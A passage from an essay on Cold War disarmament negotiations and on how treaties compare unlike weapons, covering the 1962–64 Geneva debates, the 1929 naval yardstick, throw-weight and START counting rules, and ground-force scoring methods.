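B still has its 2 to 1 lead on land, but A has lost its 2 to 1 lead in missiles. Whether this gives B a military advantage depends on what A's extra missiles were for. If A needed them only to deter a nuclear attack, it has lost nothing it needs. If A also relied on them to deter B's army from invading an ally, it is worse off. NATO did rely on American nuclear weapons in this way, which is why Washington saw the umbrella as one-sided while Moscow saw it as generous.

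### The debate in Washington

In November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, Foster sent Kennedy recommendations for the next round at Geneva. He proposed instructions to keep defending the "basic equity" of the 30 percent cut. Foster (1962), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, pointed out that the Soviet Union now accepted equal percentages for many weapons but wanted much larger cuts in the category that mattered most to the West. An agreed limit on intercontinental missiles would also require the United States to give up a larger share of its force than the Soviet Union would.

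Each side asked for equal percentage cuts where it was ahead and something closer to an equal ceiling where it was behind. The United States wanted percentage cuts in missiles and bombers and a ceiling on troops. The Soviet Union wanted a small agreed number of missiles and percentage cuts in tanks and guns.

Foster proposed asking whether the Soviet Union would take larger percentage cuts in medium-range missiles, tanks and artillery, where it had more. The United States would only then consider even a modest difference in the percentages. Kennedy approved the memorandum, but on the understanding that this meant only exploring whether the Soviet Union would bargain seriously.

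Foster also suggested starting with a category in which the two sides were fairly even. Possibly from July 1963, each side would fly 30 medium bombers a month (American B-47s and Soviet Badgers) to a neutral country for destruction, until each had given up 720. Judging that exchange did not require a theory of the whole military balance. It was also a small sacrifice for the United States, which was already retiring its B-47s, though more slowly.

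By the summer of 1963 Foster's agency wanted to go further. It had drafted a "separable first stage" that would cut strategic delivery vehicles by 50 to 75 percent, with no matching cut in conventional forces. The president's senior advisers discussed the draft on 8 July and disagreed sharply, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals*.

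Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed the plan. He said it would waste the West's nuclear superiority without a substantial cut in Soviet conventional strength in return, and would make the American deterrent less credible, especially to the NATO allies. He thought it might even increase the risk of war. He also doubted that starting with strategic weapons was in America's interest, because the Soviet Union had proposed the same thing.

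General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, agreed with McNamara. Foster thought cuts of this size would reduce both the risk of war and the damage a war would cause. His deputy, Adrian Fisher, questioned whether the conventional gap was as large as McNamara assumed. Staff discussions had suggested it was smaller than people had thought, particularly if one compared NATO with the Warsaw Pact instead of the United States with the Soviet Union. McNamara and Taylor replied that the estimate had not changed significantly.

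Paragraph 5 requires Fisher's comparison, since the rule covers any "group of States". If the West European armies could defend themselves against the Warsaw Pact, the United States could safely give up much of its nuclear lead. The advisers disagreed about how strong the Soviet army was, so they could not say whether the plan met the balance criterion.

McNamara's remedy was to cut conventional and strategic arms by the same percentage, preferably 30 percent at first and more later. Fisher warned that this might hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, because the Soviets had more weapons in reserve.

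Suppose A has 5,000 tanks of one type, 4,500 with its divisions and 500 in storage, while B has 10,000, half with its divisions and half in storage. A 30 percent cut requires B to destroy 3,000 tanks, all of which it can take from storage. A must destroy 1,500, so it loses 1,000 from its divisions even if it empties its storage. The same percentage cut therefore weakens only A's fighting units. Fisher doubted that limits on manpower would solve this, presumably because a state with spare weapons can call up reservists to use them.

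McNamara answered that they would need a more precise plan for conventional forces. That was reasonable, but the United States had been defending the 30 percent cut at Geneva for more than a year as the balanced option. Its own officials now appeared unsure whether the cut was balanced, and some seemed to think it favoured the Soviet Union.

Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, also raised the possibility that the Soviet Union might simply withdraw ten divisions from East Germany, as an example of disarmament by reciprocal steps. McNamara suggested using the opportunity to build up NATO's forces, because the allies would then find a conventional balance more plausible. Rusk thought such a build-up politically unrealistic. McNamara would have seen the build-up as correcting an imbalance, but a Soviet planner would have seen it as a rival taking advantage of a concession.

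Rusk suggested that the United States might conceivably accept 50 percent in the first stage, and McNamara agreed, but Foster doubted that this was acceptable with China outside the treaty. Under the American outline, all militarily significant states had to join before the second stage began. Until then, the United States and the Soviet Union could stay in balance with each other while both lost ground to a state outside the treaty.

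The meeting did not adopt the separable first stage. Rusk told Averell Harriman, who was about to leave for talks in Moscow, to ask how the Soviet Union proposed to deal with conventional forces.

### The extended umbrella and the Indian proposal

On 19 September 1963 Gromyko extended the umbrella to the end of the third stage, so that each power would keep some missiles until disarmament was complete. The Swedish delegate at the UN welcomed this as a fundamental change. She thought the great powers would take much less of a risk in starting to disarm if their military security was assured throughout.

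On 24 March 1964, India proposed a compromise in which both sides would reduce their delivery vehicles to the minimum needed for deterrence as early as practicable, and keep that minimum until the end of the disarmament process. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Meeting* (1964), the Indian delegate, R. K. Nehru, argued on 30 June that nuclear weapons might have helped to keep an uneasy peace, but that both arsenals were far larger than deterrence required and the excess was itself a danger.

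Nehru also found the Western position inconsistent. The United States maintained that only uniform cuts in all armaments could preserve the balance, yet it had also proposed an early freeze on strategic delivery vehicles and bomb material without freezing everything else. He asked why the parties could not reduce one kind of weapon first if they could stop producing it first without upsetting the balance.

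The United States could have answered that a freeze leaves each side with whatever lead it has, while a deep cut to a low number removes the lead. But it would then have conceded that it aimed to preserve a particular lead, which is harder to defend as a neutral principle.

India was also careful about its own security. Nehru said that nuclear disarmament should not encourage an "adventurist Power" with superior conventional forces. He did not name China, but he clearly meant it, since China had defeated India in a border war in 1962. His proposal left a working group to decide whether the two sides would keep equal or unequal numbers of missiles, and when the reduction would take place.

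Nigeria's delegate, Obi, had made a similar suggestion a week earlier. He opposed any agreement that would radically disrupt the existing balance. He also warned against dealing with nuclear weapons while ignoring conventional ones, because a state tempted to attack with conventional weapons might start a war that became nuclear. He proposed accepting an umbrella at the "earliest possible point" in the process and destroying all other delivery vehicles at the earliest possible time. The two sides disagreed about exactly when that was, so his proposal did not settle the main question.

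All sides accepted a working group but disagreed about its instructions. Zorin, who now represented the Soviet Union at Geneva, wanted the committee to accept the umbrella in principle first and leave the experts to work out the numbers. The United States wanted the group to examine every proposal, including its own percentage cuts. Zorin argued that detailed talks succeed only after agreement in principle, and cited the test ban treaty of 1963 as an example. But he and McCloy had agreed on eight principles in 1961, and their governments had disputed the meaning of the fifth ever since.

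On 25 August 1964, Britain's delegate raised the substantive objection that it was unreasonable to expect states to destroy so much of their "main means of security" so quickly without much greater confidence beforehand. Klusák quoted the passage two weeks later. By September the group still had no agreed instructions.

The British objection was about speed and trust, and India had left the speed open. Governments could have asked the experts how many missiles made a minimum deterrent, and what cut in Soviet ground forces would have to accompany it, without committing themselves to the answer. If Moscow wanted an agreement, its insistence on a commitment before any study seems to have been a mistake. The Western governments had little reason to refuse such a study except that they disliked where it might lead.

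### Did either side expect its plan to be accepted?

John Spanier and Joseph Nogee, in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), argued that the whole negotiation was a game. Each side filled its proposals with attractive measures and added at least one clause, a "joker", that the other could not accept. The proposer could then blame the other side for blocking disarmament when it refused. Their examples came mostly from earlier rounds, but the charge fits the 1962 plans fairly well.

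In the Soviet draft, the obvious candidate is the closure of all foreign bases within 15 months. This would have ended the American military presence in Europe and Asia before the United States had seen whether the Soviet Union would comply. In the American outline, it is the inspection of retained forces, including searches of whole zones of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had long called such inspection espionage, and McCloy had failed to get it into the Agreed Principles.

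American documents give the charge some support. Foster told Kennedy in November 1962 that his proposed changes would "certainly not produce a disarmament agreement", and recommended them mainly as a signal of good faith. In July 1963 McNamara complained that the government was spending too much time on proposals of possible propaganda value. At the same meeting the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, remarked that the Defense Department had seemed to prefer not to reduce conventional forces at all. The outline then under discussion at Geneva would have cut American conventional weapons by 30 percent.

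But McNamara raised much the same objections in that closed meeting as Western delegates did in public. He argued at length about credibility, inspection and the size of the Soviet army, which he would hardly have needed to do among his own colleagues if the American position had been only a pose. Kennedy had also ordered a study of whether the United States could transfer 50,000 kilograms of uranium to peaceful uses in exchange for 40,000 from the Soviet Union. His willingness to consider giving up more than the other side suggests that he did not expect the offer to be refused.

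The evidence about the Soviet Union is more limited because it is mostly public conduct. The Soviets had sound military reasons for both of their main demands. American bombers and missiles operated from bases near Soviet borders, and a 30 percent cut would have preserved Soviet inferiority in long-range weapons. Resisting inspection also makes sense for a state whose missile force was weaker than it pretended. The umbrella is the strongest evidence against the charge, since Gromyko twice relaxed the feature of the draft that the West had attacked most. But he did not relax the demand on bases, and a government that wanted only to look reasonable might have made the same concessions.

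The base clause could easily have been both sincere and designed for refusal, though the joker theory also assumes that a clause must be one or the other. Soviet leaders would have been delighted to see the Americans leave Europe, and could also benefit from a refusal. American demands for inspection could have served both purposes too. Each government probably proposed the order of steps that suited its own security and didn't much mind that the other would reject it.

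A serious attempt at compromise would have offered to reduce both sides' leads in the same stage, cutting American bombers and missiles along with Soviet tanks and medium-range missiles. Foster's question of November 1962 and McNamara's demand for compensation both pointed in this direction, but neither man said how many tanks would be fair compensation for a bomber.

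## Comparing unlike weapons on a common scale

A drafter needs a common scale, a single unit for adding up unlike weapons, to say how many tanks would be fair compensation for a bomber. Negotiators and military staffs have built several since the 1920s, and they all work in much the same way. The drafter lists both sides' weapons, chooses the properties that matter (such as range, firepower or armour), and gives each type of weapon a weight based on those properties. The drafter then multiplies the number of weapons of each type by its weight and adds up the results for each side, and the side with the higher total is ahead.

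The arithmetic is easy. Most of the disagreement is about the weights, and with good reason.

### How the weights decide the result

In the example of Side A and Side B, suppose a missile counts as one point and a division as w points. A's 1,000 missiles and 50 divisions total 1,000 + 50w points, and B's 500 missiles and 100 divisions total 500 + 100w. The totals are equal when w is 10.

| A division counts as | Side A's total | Side B's total | Who is ahead |
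| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 missiles | 1,250 | 1,000 | A, by 250 |
| 10 missiles | 1,500 | 1,500 | Neither |
| 20 missiles | 2,000 | 2,500 | B, by 500 |

Counting weapons more carefully won't show which row is right, because their relative value depends on the kind of war. Extra divisions would hardly matter in an all-out nuclear war, and the missiles would hardly matter in a border war that neither side would risk turning nuclear. Each government can also work out in advance which weight suits it, so A will argue for one below 10 and B for one above.

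Suppose they nevertheless agree to count a missile as 1 point and a division as 10, and that each will reduce its forces to 1,000 points, keeping whatever mix it likes. A could disband its whole army and keep 1,000 missiles, while B could scrap all its missiles and keep 100 divisions. Their totals would be equal, but A couldn't hold its frontier and B couldn't deter a nuclear attack. A scale that only adds up points counts the hundredth division the same as the first, and it allows a side to make up for having none of one weapon by having enough of another.

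### The naval yardstick of 1929

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by total tonnage, with 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. Tonnage was a tolerable scale for battleships because they were fairly similar. Cruisers, the next size down, varied much more. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8-inch calibre, but set no limit on how many a country could build.

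The two largest navies wanted different ships. The US Navy expected to fight Japan in the western Pacific, where it had almost no usable bases, so it wanted big cruisers with 8-inch guns and a range of at least 10,000 nautical miles. Britain had to protect trade routes all over the world, so it wanted at least 70 cruisers, 55 of them small, with 6-inch guns. A thesis in the Navy Department Library puts the British fleet at 500,000 tons, while the Americans would accept at most 400,000. The 1927 Geneva conference broke down over this disagreement.

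In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson suggested a "yardstick" that would compare cruisers by fighting value instead of raw tonnage. The idea was not quite new. As *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* notes, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had asked the navy for a yardstick in 1921. The July telegram in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929) sets out how the new one would work. The standard was a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, and the two governments would measure every other cruiser against it by displacement (its weight in tons), age and guns. The Americans thought speed and armour followed from these and needed no separate treatment. As a formula:

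equivalent tonnage = displacement × discount for age × discount for guns

The telegram left the size of the discounts to the naval experts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ship loses 3 percent of its value a year and that having 6-inch guns reduces its value by another 20 percent. A ten-year-old, 7,000-ton cruiser then counts as 7,000 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 3,920 tons. If the discount for guns is 50 percent, it counts as 2,450 tons. For a fleet of 30 such ships, the difference is about 44,000 tons, or more than four new heavy cruisers.

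Both governments had agreed on parity, so a steep discount favoured Britain, which could then keep more small ships within the same total. In August 1929, *Reduction of Sea Power* in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News reported that a low valuation for cruisers on police duties was expected to reconcile the two sides. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, valued a large cruiser at anywhere from two and a half to four and a half small ones. He also told Charles Dawes, the American ambassador, that large cruisers were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft".

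These estimates are more reasonable than they look, because the number of small cruisers that equals one large one depends on the job, and the two navies had different jobs in mind. In a gun battle, a cruiser with 8-inch guns can hit a smaller one while staying out of its range, and might sink several in turn. For escorting merchant ships, two small cruisers are better than one large one because they can be in two places.

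According to the State Department, MacDonald wrote that summer that "we can do little now without the yardstick". Dawes thought naval experts could define one, but in *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* he said that if experts from several countries met to agree on it, "I personally should expect a failure to agree."

The American government had also hoped to use the yardstick for transfers between classes of ship, and the State Department proposed this on 11 July. But the navy's General Board, the senior officers who advised on ship design, thought it impossible to compare one class with another and feared that the yardstick would leave the United States behind. President Hoover and his secretary of state, Henry Stimson, also became less enthusiastic about it, partly because they didn't want the public debate to become technical.

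The negotiators settled most of the dispute by ordinary bargaining, without a common scale. By 11 September, according to a later telegram from the State Department, they were only three ships apart. The Americans wanted 21 heavy cruisers, while the British wanted them to have 18, with perhaps four 6-inch cruisers in place of the other three. In the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929), Dawes put the remaining gap at 30,000 tons of cruisers out of a total of 2,400,000 tons.

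People kept using the yardstick as a debating point. In January 1930, a newspaper article, *The American Fleet*, cited it as proof that the American navy was already superior, with 45 more heavy guns than the British.

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 split cruisers into two classes, based on whether their guns exceeded 6.1 inches in calibre, and set a separate limit for each. Some of the limits below come from Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history website.

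| | Britain | United States | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy cruisers | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 192,200 | 143,500 | 100,450 |

The treaty kept one exchange rate. For each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. This implies that a ton of light cruiser was worth about two thirds of a ton of heavy cruiser.

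The negotiators probably chose the odd figure to make the two navies' total cruiser tonnage match, not as an estimate of fighting value. Britain's 15 heavy cruisers came to 146,800 tons, and its total for heavy and light cruisers was 339,000. If the United States had swapped all three ships, it would have had 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, a total of 338,998. The negotiators seem to have agreed on parity first and worked backwards to the yardstick, although the yardstick was supposed to determine what parity was.

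### Destructive capability in the American plan of 1962

The American outline of April 1962 avoided most comparisons between weapons, because each party would cut every type it had by 30 percent. Comparison was still a problem for new production. Parties could build some weapons during the first stage if they destroyed others in the same category, so a party might destroy ten old missiles and build ten much more powerful ones.

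The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency therefore added a second test for aircraft with an empty weight of 15,000 kilograms or more and missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more. If a party built new weapons in one of these categories, both the number of weapons in the category and their total destructive capability had to fall by 10 percent a year.

Suppose a party has 100 missiles, each with a destructive capability of 1. After three years it may have at most 70 missiles with a total capability of 70. If it builds ten new missiles with a capability of 3 each, they use up 30 of the 70 units of capability, so it can keep only 40 of the old ones, for a total of 50 missiles instead of 70.

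The outline did not define destructive capability. Foster recorded in March 1962 that Kennedy's advisers regarded full loaded weight as "a possible yardstick", but the president let the delegates in Geneva make the proposal without saying how to measure destructive capability.

Weight is a useful measure for a treaty because inspectors can check it without opening a warhead, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a missile can do. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, weighed about 280 tonnes at launch. The American Atlas weighed about 120 tonnes, and its later versions carried a warhead of similar power. By weight, the R-7 would have counted for more than twice as much as the Atlas, mainly because of its heavier design.

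Each party was reducing its own total, so this difference between countries would not have mattered much at first. The larger problem was that the United States was about to replace the Atlas with the Minuteman, which weighed about 30 tonnes. The Minuteman had a smaller warhead, but it used solid fuel, sat in a protected silo and could launch within about a minute. Replacing one Atlas with one Minuteman would have cut the loaded weight by three quarters while giving the United States a missile that was much harder to destroy, which a Soviet delegate could reasonably have called an advantage.

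### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on long-range nuclear weapons in 1969, they started with the simplest scale, the number of launchers. A launcher is a missile silo or a submarine tube, and satellites can count them. The interim agreement of 1972 limited the United States to 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union to 2,358.

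The Americans accepted the lower number partly because bombers, in which they were well ahead, did not count. They were also fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. A silo with a three-warhead Minuteman III counted as one launcher, as did a silo with a single-warhead missile. The limit on launchers gave both sides a reason to put more warheads on each missile, and both did.

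Many in Congress disliked the unequal numbers, and Senator Henry Jackson won a resolution calling for equality in any later treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, with lower ceilings for missiles with several warheads. Inspectors couldn't look inside the missiles, so if a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty's counting rules treated every missile of that type as having them.

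American critics of the treaty preferred to compare missiles by throw-weight, the load a missile can carry towards its target. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, had a throw-weight of about 8,800 kilograms, and the American Minuteman III about 1,150. The treaty limited the SS-18 to ten warheads, but the missile could have carried many more if the Soviet Union had abandoned the limit. Throw-weight measures this potential, and it is harder to change than the number of warheads on board.

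Throw-weight leaves out accuracy, which matters most in an attack on missile silos. A common rule of thumb is that a warhead's effectiveness against a silo is proportional to Y^(2/3)/C², where Y is its explosive yield and C is the distance by which it typically misses. Halving the miss distance makes the warhead four times as effective, an improvement that would otherwise require eight times the yield. The United States had generally chosen smaller, more accurate missiles, so a limit on throw-weight alone would have constrained the weapons the Soviet Union had invested in without limiting American accuracy.

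The START treaty of 1991 used launchers, warheads and throw-weight together. For the treaty, the two governments exchanged figures for their forces as of September 1990:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Who was ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | Soviet Union, by 11 percent |
| Warheads under the counting rules | 10,563 | 10,271 | United States, by 3 percent |
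| Missile throw-weight, tonnes | 2,361 | 6,626 | Soviet Union, by 2.8 to 1 |

The rows all describe the same forces on the same day, so a negotiator who could choose which single row to use could also determine the result.

START set separate, equal ceilings for both sides of 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads and 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight, rather than combining the three measures into a single score. The throw-weight ceiling required a 46 percent cut from the Soviet Union but none from the United States, which was already well below it.

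The warhead count did apply weights to bombers, though. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. An American bomber with such missiles counted as 10 warheads, although it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as 8, although it could carry up to 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and beyond that the full number counted.

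The argument for the discount was that bombers take hours to arrive and may have to get past air defences, so they are less useful for a surprise attack than missiles that arrive in half an hour. This is a sensible reason to count bombers for less, but it doesn't determine how much less. A hundred bombers with 16 bombs each would carry 1,600 weapons and count as 100. Under the separate rate for bombers with cruise missiles, 150 American bombers could carry 3,000 weapons and count as 1,500. The rules helped the United States more, because a larger share of its weapons was on bombers. New START, signed in 2010, went further and counted every heavy bomber as one warhead.

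### Scoring ground forces

Armies are harder to score than missiles because a division contains dozens of kinds of weapon. In the 1970s the US Army developed a method with two sets of numbers. A *weapon effectiveness index* compares weapons of the same kind, based on firepower, mobility and ability to survive. The M60A1 tank scores 1.00, for instance, and the newer M1A1 scores 1.34. A *weighted unit value* then compares different kinds of weapon, using weights the Army set by pooling the opinions of military experts.

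Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains the method with a sample division:

| Weapons | Number | Weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 300 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 690 | 73 | 25,112 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
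| Rifles and machine guns | 2,295 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Artillery | 93 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 95 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air defence guns | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| Total | | | 122,305 |

To get the tank score, for example, the analyst multiplies 150 tanks by 1.11 and 150 better ones by 1.31, adds the results to get about 363, and multiplies by 94. A standard US armoured division scores 130,458 in total. The sample division scores 122,305, or 0.94 times as much, so it is worth 0.94 *armoured division equivalents*.

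Strangely, the division's personnel carriers, which mainly carry soldiers to the battle, score over one and a half times as much as all its artillery. Small differences in a weapon's weight can also change the total substantially. Lussier gives the weight of a rifle as 3.7 in the text, while the table uses 4. If that is only rounding, it adds about 750 points to the division's score, as much as six of its best tanks.

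These scores made the Warsaw Pact's lead look smaller than a count of divisions did. Lussier estimated that, after reinforcement, the Pact could have 121 divisions in Central Europe and NATO 72, or 75 and 49 armoured division equivalents. Eleven years earlier, the CIA's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Ratios in Central Europe* (1977) had scored a smaller set of divisions by both the American method and a Soviet method found in a classified Soviet document.

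| Measure | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divisions, 1977 | 56 | 25 | 2.24 |
| American scores, 1977 | 35.64 | 18.58 | 1.92 |
| Soviet scores, 1977 | 49.30 | 26.47 | 1.86 |
| Divisions with reinforcements, 1988 | 121 | 72 | 1.7 |
| American scores with reinforcements, 1988 | 75 | 49 | 1.5 |

Soviet analysts calculated higher totals for both sides because they used a weaker standard unit, a Soviet motorised rifle division. The ratio between the two sides matters more than the totals, and it differs by only 3 percent between the two methods.

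This is surprising, because they disagreed about individual divisions. American analysts rated a Soviet tank division at 0.64 of a US armoured division, while the Soviet scores, converted to the same unit by the CIA, put it at 0.85. The difference nearly disappears in the totals because the Soviet scores for NATO were higher as well. American divisions did not score much higher under the Soviet method, so most of the increase must have come from the West German, British and other allied divisions, which Soviet planners apparently rated more highly than American planners did.

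The CIA's comparison is the best evidence that rivals can agree on a common scale, or at least on its results. But both staffs had made their scores in secret, for their own planning rather than for negotiations, so they had good reason to be accurate. If the scores had decided how many divisions each side could keep, each government would have had a reason to underrate its own weapons and overrate the other side's.

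Published estimates from the 1980s differed much more. In the Pentagon's figures for 1987, which left out France and Spain, the Warsaw Pact had 230 divisions to NATO's 121 across all of Europe, and more than twice as many tanks. Lussier pointed out that NATO was slightly ahead in active ground troops, by 2,385,000 to 2,292,000, if one included France and Spain and counted only the Pact forces meant for Central Europe.

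Even with the weapon scores held constant, the ratio varied widely with assumptions about who would fight and how soon:

| Assumptions | Warsaw Pact's ratio to NATO |
| --- | --- |
| NATO mobilises at once, France fights, Poland and Czechoslovakia stay out | Below 1.0 for 40 days, never above 1.3 |
| NATO mobilises after 4 days, all allies fight | Peaks at 1.9, falls to 1.2, then settles at about 1.6 |
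| NATO mobilises after 7 days, France stays out, Poland and Czechoslovakia fight | Peaks above 3.7, always above 1.7 |

All these figures cover the first 90 days after the Pact mobilises. The cases also differ in how long the least prepared Soviet divisions take to get ready, from 25 to 90 days.

Experts also disagreed about how to interpret the result. Most thought NATO could hold if the overall ratio stayed below some limit, but they put that limit anywhere from 1.2 to 2.0. The middle case falls within that range, so it could mean either a successful defence or a defeat.

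Weapon quality affected the ratio much less than these assumptions did. Lussier estimated that about $48 billion of modern weapons for US forces would lower the ratio by only 2 percent.

### Weights that change with the battle

Ground-force scores have several weaknesses that better data would not fix, most of which Lussier acknowledged. The method leaves out training, leadership, supplies and aircraft, and it assumes that every additional weapon is as useful as the first. An army that acted on that assumption would buy only the weapon that gave the most points per dollar.

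Weapon scores also leave out readiness, since a tank has the same score whether or not anyone is trained to drive it. Only 52 of the Warsaw Pact's 121 divisions were fully ready for combat in peacetime, and the least prepared had about a fifth of their soldiers.

The value of a weapon also depends on what the enemy has. *Cutting Some Trees to See the Forest*, from RAND, an American research institute that works largely for the military, calls a single firepower score an extreme case of aggregation. It concludes that a method of adding up forces should account for the opponent's specific capabilities, which scores for isolated weapons don't do.

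An episode from the 1980s shows how large the effect can be. The Soviet Union began fitting its tanks with reactive armour, boxes that explode outwards when a missile hits them. The defence analyst Phillip Karber said that this could make 95 percent of NATO's infantry antitank missiles less effective. Antitank weapons make up about a fifth of the sample division's score. If they lost half their effect, the division would fall from 0.94 to 0.84 armoured division equivalents without losing a single weapon. (The US Army thought it could modify its missiles to cope.)

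One solution is to adjust the scores for the circumstances, as the American military historian Trevor Dupuy did in his models of past battles. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2018), he scored the weapons, added up the scores for each force, and adjusted the totals for the situation to get the two sides' relative combat power. He also adjusted the weapons' values for environmental variables when adding up the scores.

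RAND developed a more elaborate version, which Allen (1992) describes in *Situational Force Scoring*. The four-stage method starts by adjusting the strength assigned to infantry, armour and artillery according to the terrain, the type of engagement and the mix of weapons on both sides.

In an invented example, one army has 800 points of armour and 200 of infantry on a fixed scale, and another has 400 of armour and 600 of infantry, so each has 1,000 points. Armour counts for 1.2 times its normal value in open country and 0.6 times in mountains. Infantry counts for 0.7 times its normal value in open country and 1.5 times in mountains.

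| Where they fight | First army | Second army |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed scale | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Open country | 1,100 | 900 |
| Mountains | 780 | 1,140 |

When the weights given to weapons depend on the battle, the same two armies can be equal in one battle and unequal, in either direction, in another. This is more realistic than using a single set of weights, and it is useful to a general who knows where the battle will be. It is much less useful to someone drafting a treaty, who needs one set of numbers that both sides will accept for years. The parties would have to agree on which battles to consider, how likely each was, and a separate set of weights for each. The war-outcome test has the same problem.

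Planners still use scores for other purposes. When RAND built a board game to study a Russian attack on the Baltic states, it scored individual weapons down to light machine guns, added up the scores for each unit, and adjusted the totals for training and supplies. The Dupuy Institute's *Are They Channeling Trevor Dupuy?* (2016) noted how much this resembled Dupuy's old approach.

Analysts also used scores to judge treaties. In *Effects of a CFE Treaty* (1990), the Congressional Budget Office applied the Army's method to the proposed treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The treaty itself assigned no points to weapons. It set separate ceilings for each alliance, including 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft, and did not allow either alliance to trade one kind of weapon for another.

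### What a common scale can still do

A common scale works best for weapons of the same category. Two governments might argue over whether an M1A1 tank is worth 1.34 or 1.5 M60A1s, but their disagreement would be limited because both tanks do the same job. A treaty drafter can use such an index to stop a party from replacing weak weapons with an equal number of strong ones, which was the purpose of the 1962 rule on destructive capability.

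A drafter can use the scale to compare across categories without choosing a weight, by checking whether a schedule's result depends on it. For Side A and Side B, the 30 percent cut leaves the ratio of their totals unchanged at any weight, and equal ceilings of 350 missiles and 35 divisions leave them level at any weight. But under those ceilings, A gives up a lead if a division is worth fewer than 10 missiles, and B gives one up if it is worth more. Abolishing all missiles leaves B ahead by 2 to 1 whatever a division is worth, so A can reject that schedule without discussing weights.

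The same check can be applied to the amended Soviet plan, which leaves each side with 200 missiles, A with 35 divisions and B with 70. If a division is worth 10 missiles, both sides start with 1,500 points, and A ends with 550 and B with 900. If a division is worth 20 missiles, B starts with 1.25 times A's total and ends with almost 1.8 times. B's total rises relative to A's at every possible weight.

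B can still reply, with some justification, that A needs only 200 missiles for deterrence. If so, A's first 200 missiles are worth far more than its other 800, and no fixed weight per missile can represent that difference.

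## Trading unlike weapons without a common scale

Two governments can trade weapons without agreeing on what any of them is worth. Each only has to fear the weapons the other gives up more than it values the ones it gives up itself. The same idea underlies methods for dividing goods fairly. Each party judges its share by its own values, so the parties, as *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) puts it, "don't have to agree on what is valuable".

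Suppose Side A offers to give up 200 missiles if Side B gives up 20 divisions. A thinks a division is worth 15 missiles, and B thinks it is worth 5. A believes it is eliminating the equivalent of 300 missiles in exchange for 200, and B believes it is giving up the equivalent of 100 missiles to eliminate 200, so both should accept. If the valuations were reversed, A would want at least 40 divisions for its 200 missiles, and B would give up at most 13. So a trade is possible only if each side values the other's weapons, relative to its own, more highly than their owner does.

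A trade that both sides prefer passes the own-security test, at least as each government applies it. One side may still gain much more than the other, and a strict reader of paragraph 5 could call the difference an advantage. But each side measures its gain on its own scale, so nobody can say how large the difference is.

### Lists, bombers and uranium

At disarmament talks in London in May 1957, the Soviet Union had proposed a first cut of 15 percent in armaments. The American delegate, Harold Stassen, objected in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (1957), which he gave to his Soviet counterpart, Zorin, that with only partial inspection nobody could know the total from which the 15 percent would be cut. The United States did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had, and Moscow did not want to report them all.

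He suggested that each side offer a list of specific quantities of named types of weapon. The weapons had to be significant ones made since the Second World War, so neither side could meet its obligation with old stock. The Soviet Union would present its list first, and the United States would respond with one. They would then negotiate the two lists against each other, without using percentages, and put the agreed weapons in depots under international supervision. Britain and France would also submit lists.

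This removes the need for a common scale and a complete count, because both sides can check that 1,000 tanks have arrived at a depot without knowing how many remain. But the number remaining affects what the trade is worth, since giving up 1,000 tanks is a large sacrifice for an army that has 5,000 and a small one for an army that has 30,000. The idea was never tried. Stassen had given Zorin the paper before America's allies had seen it, Washington made him ask for it back, and the talks ended that September without agreement.

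The memorandum also offered an unequal trade in bomb material. Once production for weapons had stopped, the nuclear powers would transfer some of their stocks to peaceful uses. Stassen noted that one could argue that the Soviet Union should supply half of each transfer, with Britain and the United States together supplying the other half. He was willing to subtract the British share first and have the Soviet Union and the United States split the rest equally, or even 47 to 53, with the United States giving more. If 200 kilograms remained after the British share, the 47 to 53 split would have the Soviet Union transfer 94 and the United States 106.

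Later American offers were more generous in kilograms. In March 1962 Kennedy decided to propose that each side contribute 50,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and to study a trade of 50,000 American kilograms for 40,000 Soviet. By November Foster wanted negotiators to suggest an unequal ratio in private, to find out whether the ratio was what troubled the Soviet Union. By 1965 the United States was publicly offering 60,000 kilograms for 40,000 Soviet kilograms. The American share of the combined total had risen from 53 percent to 60 percent.

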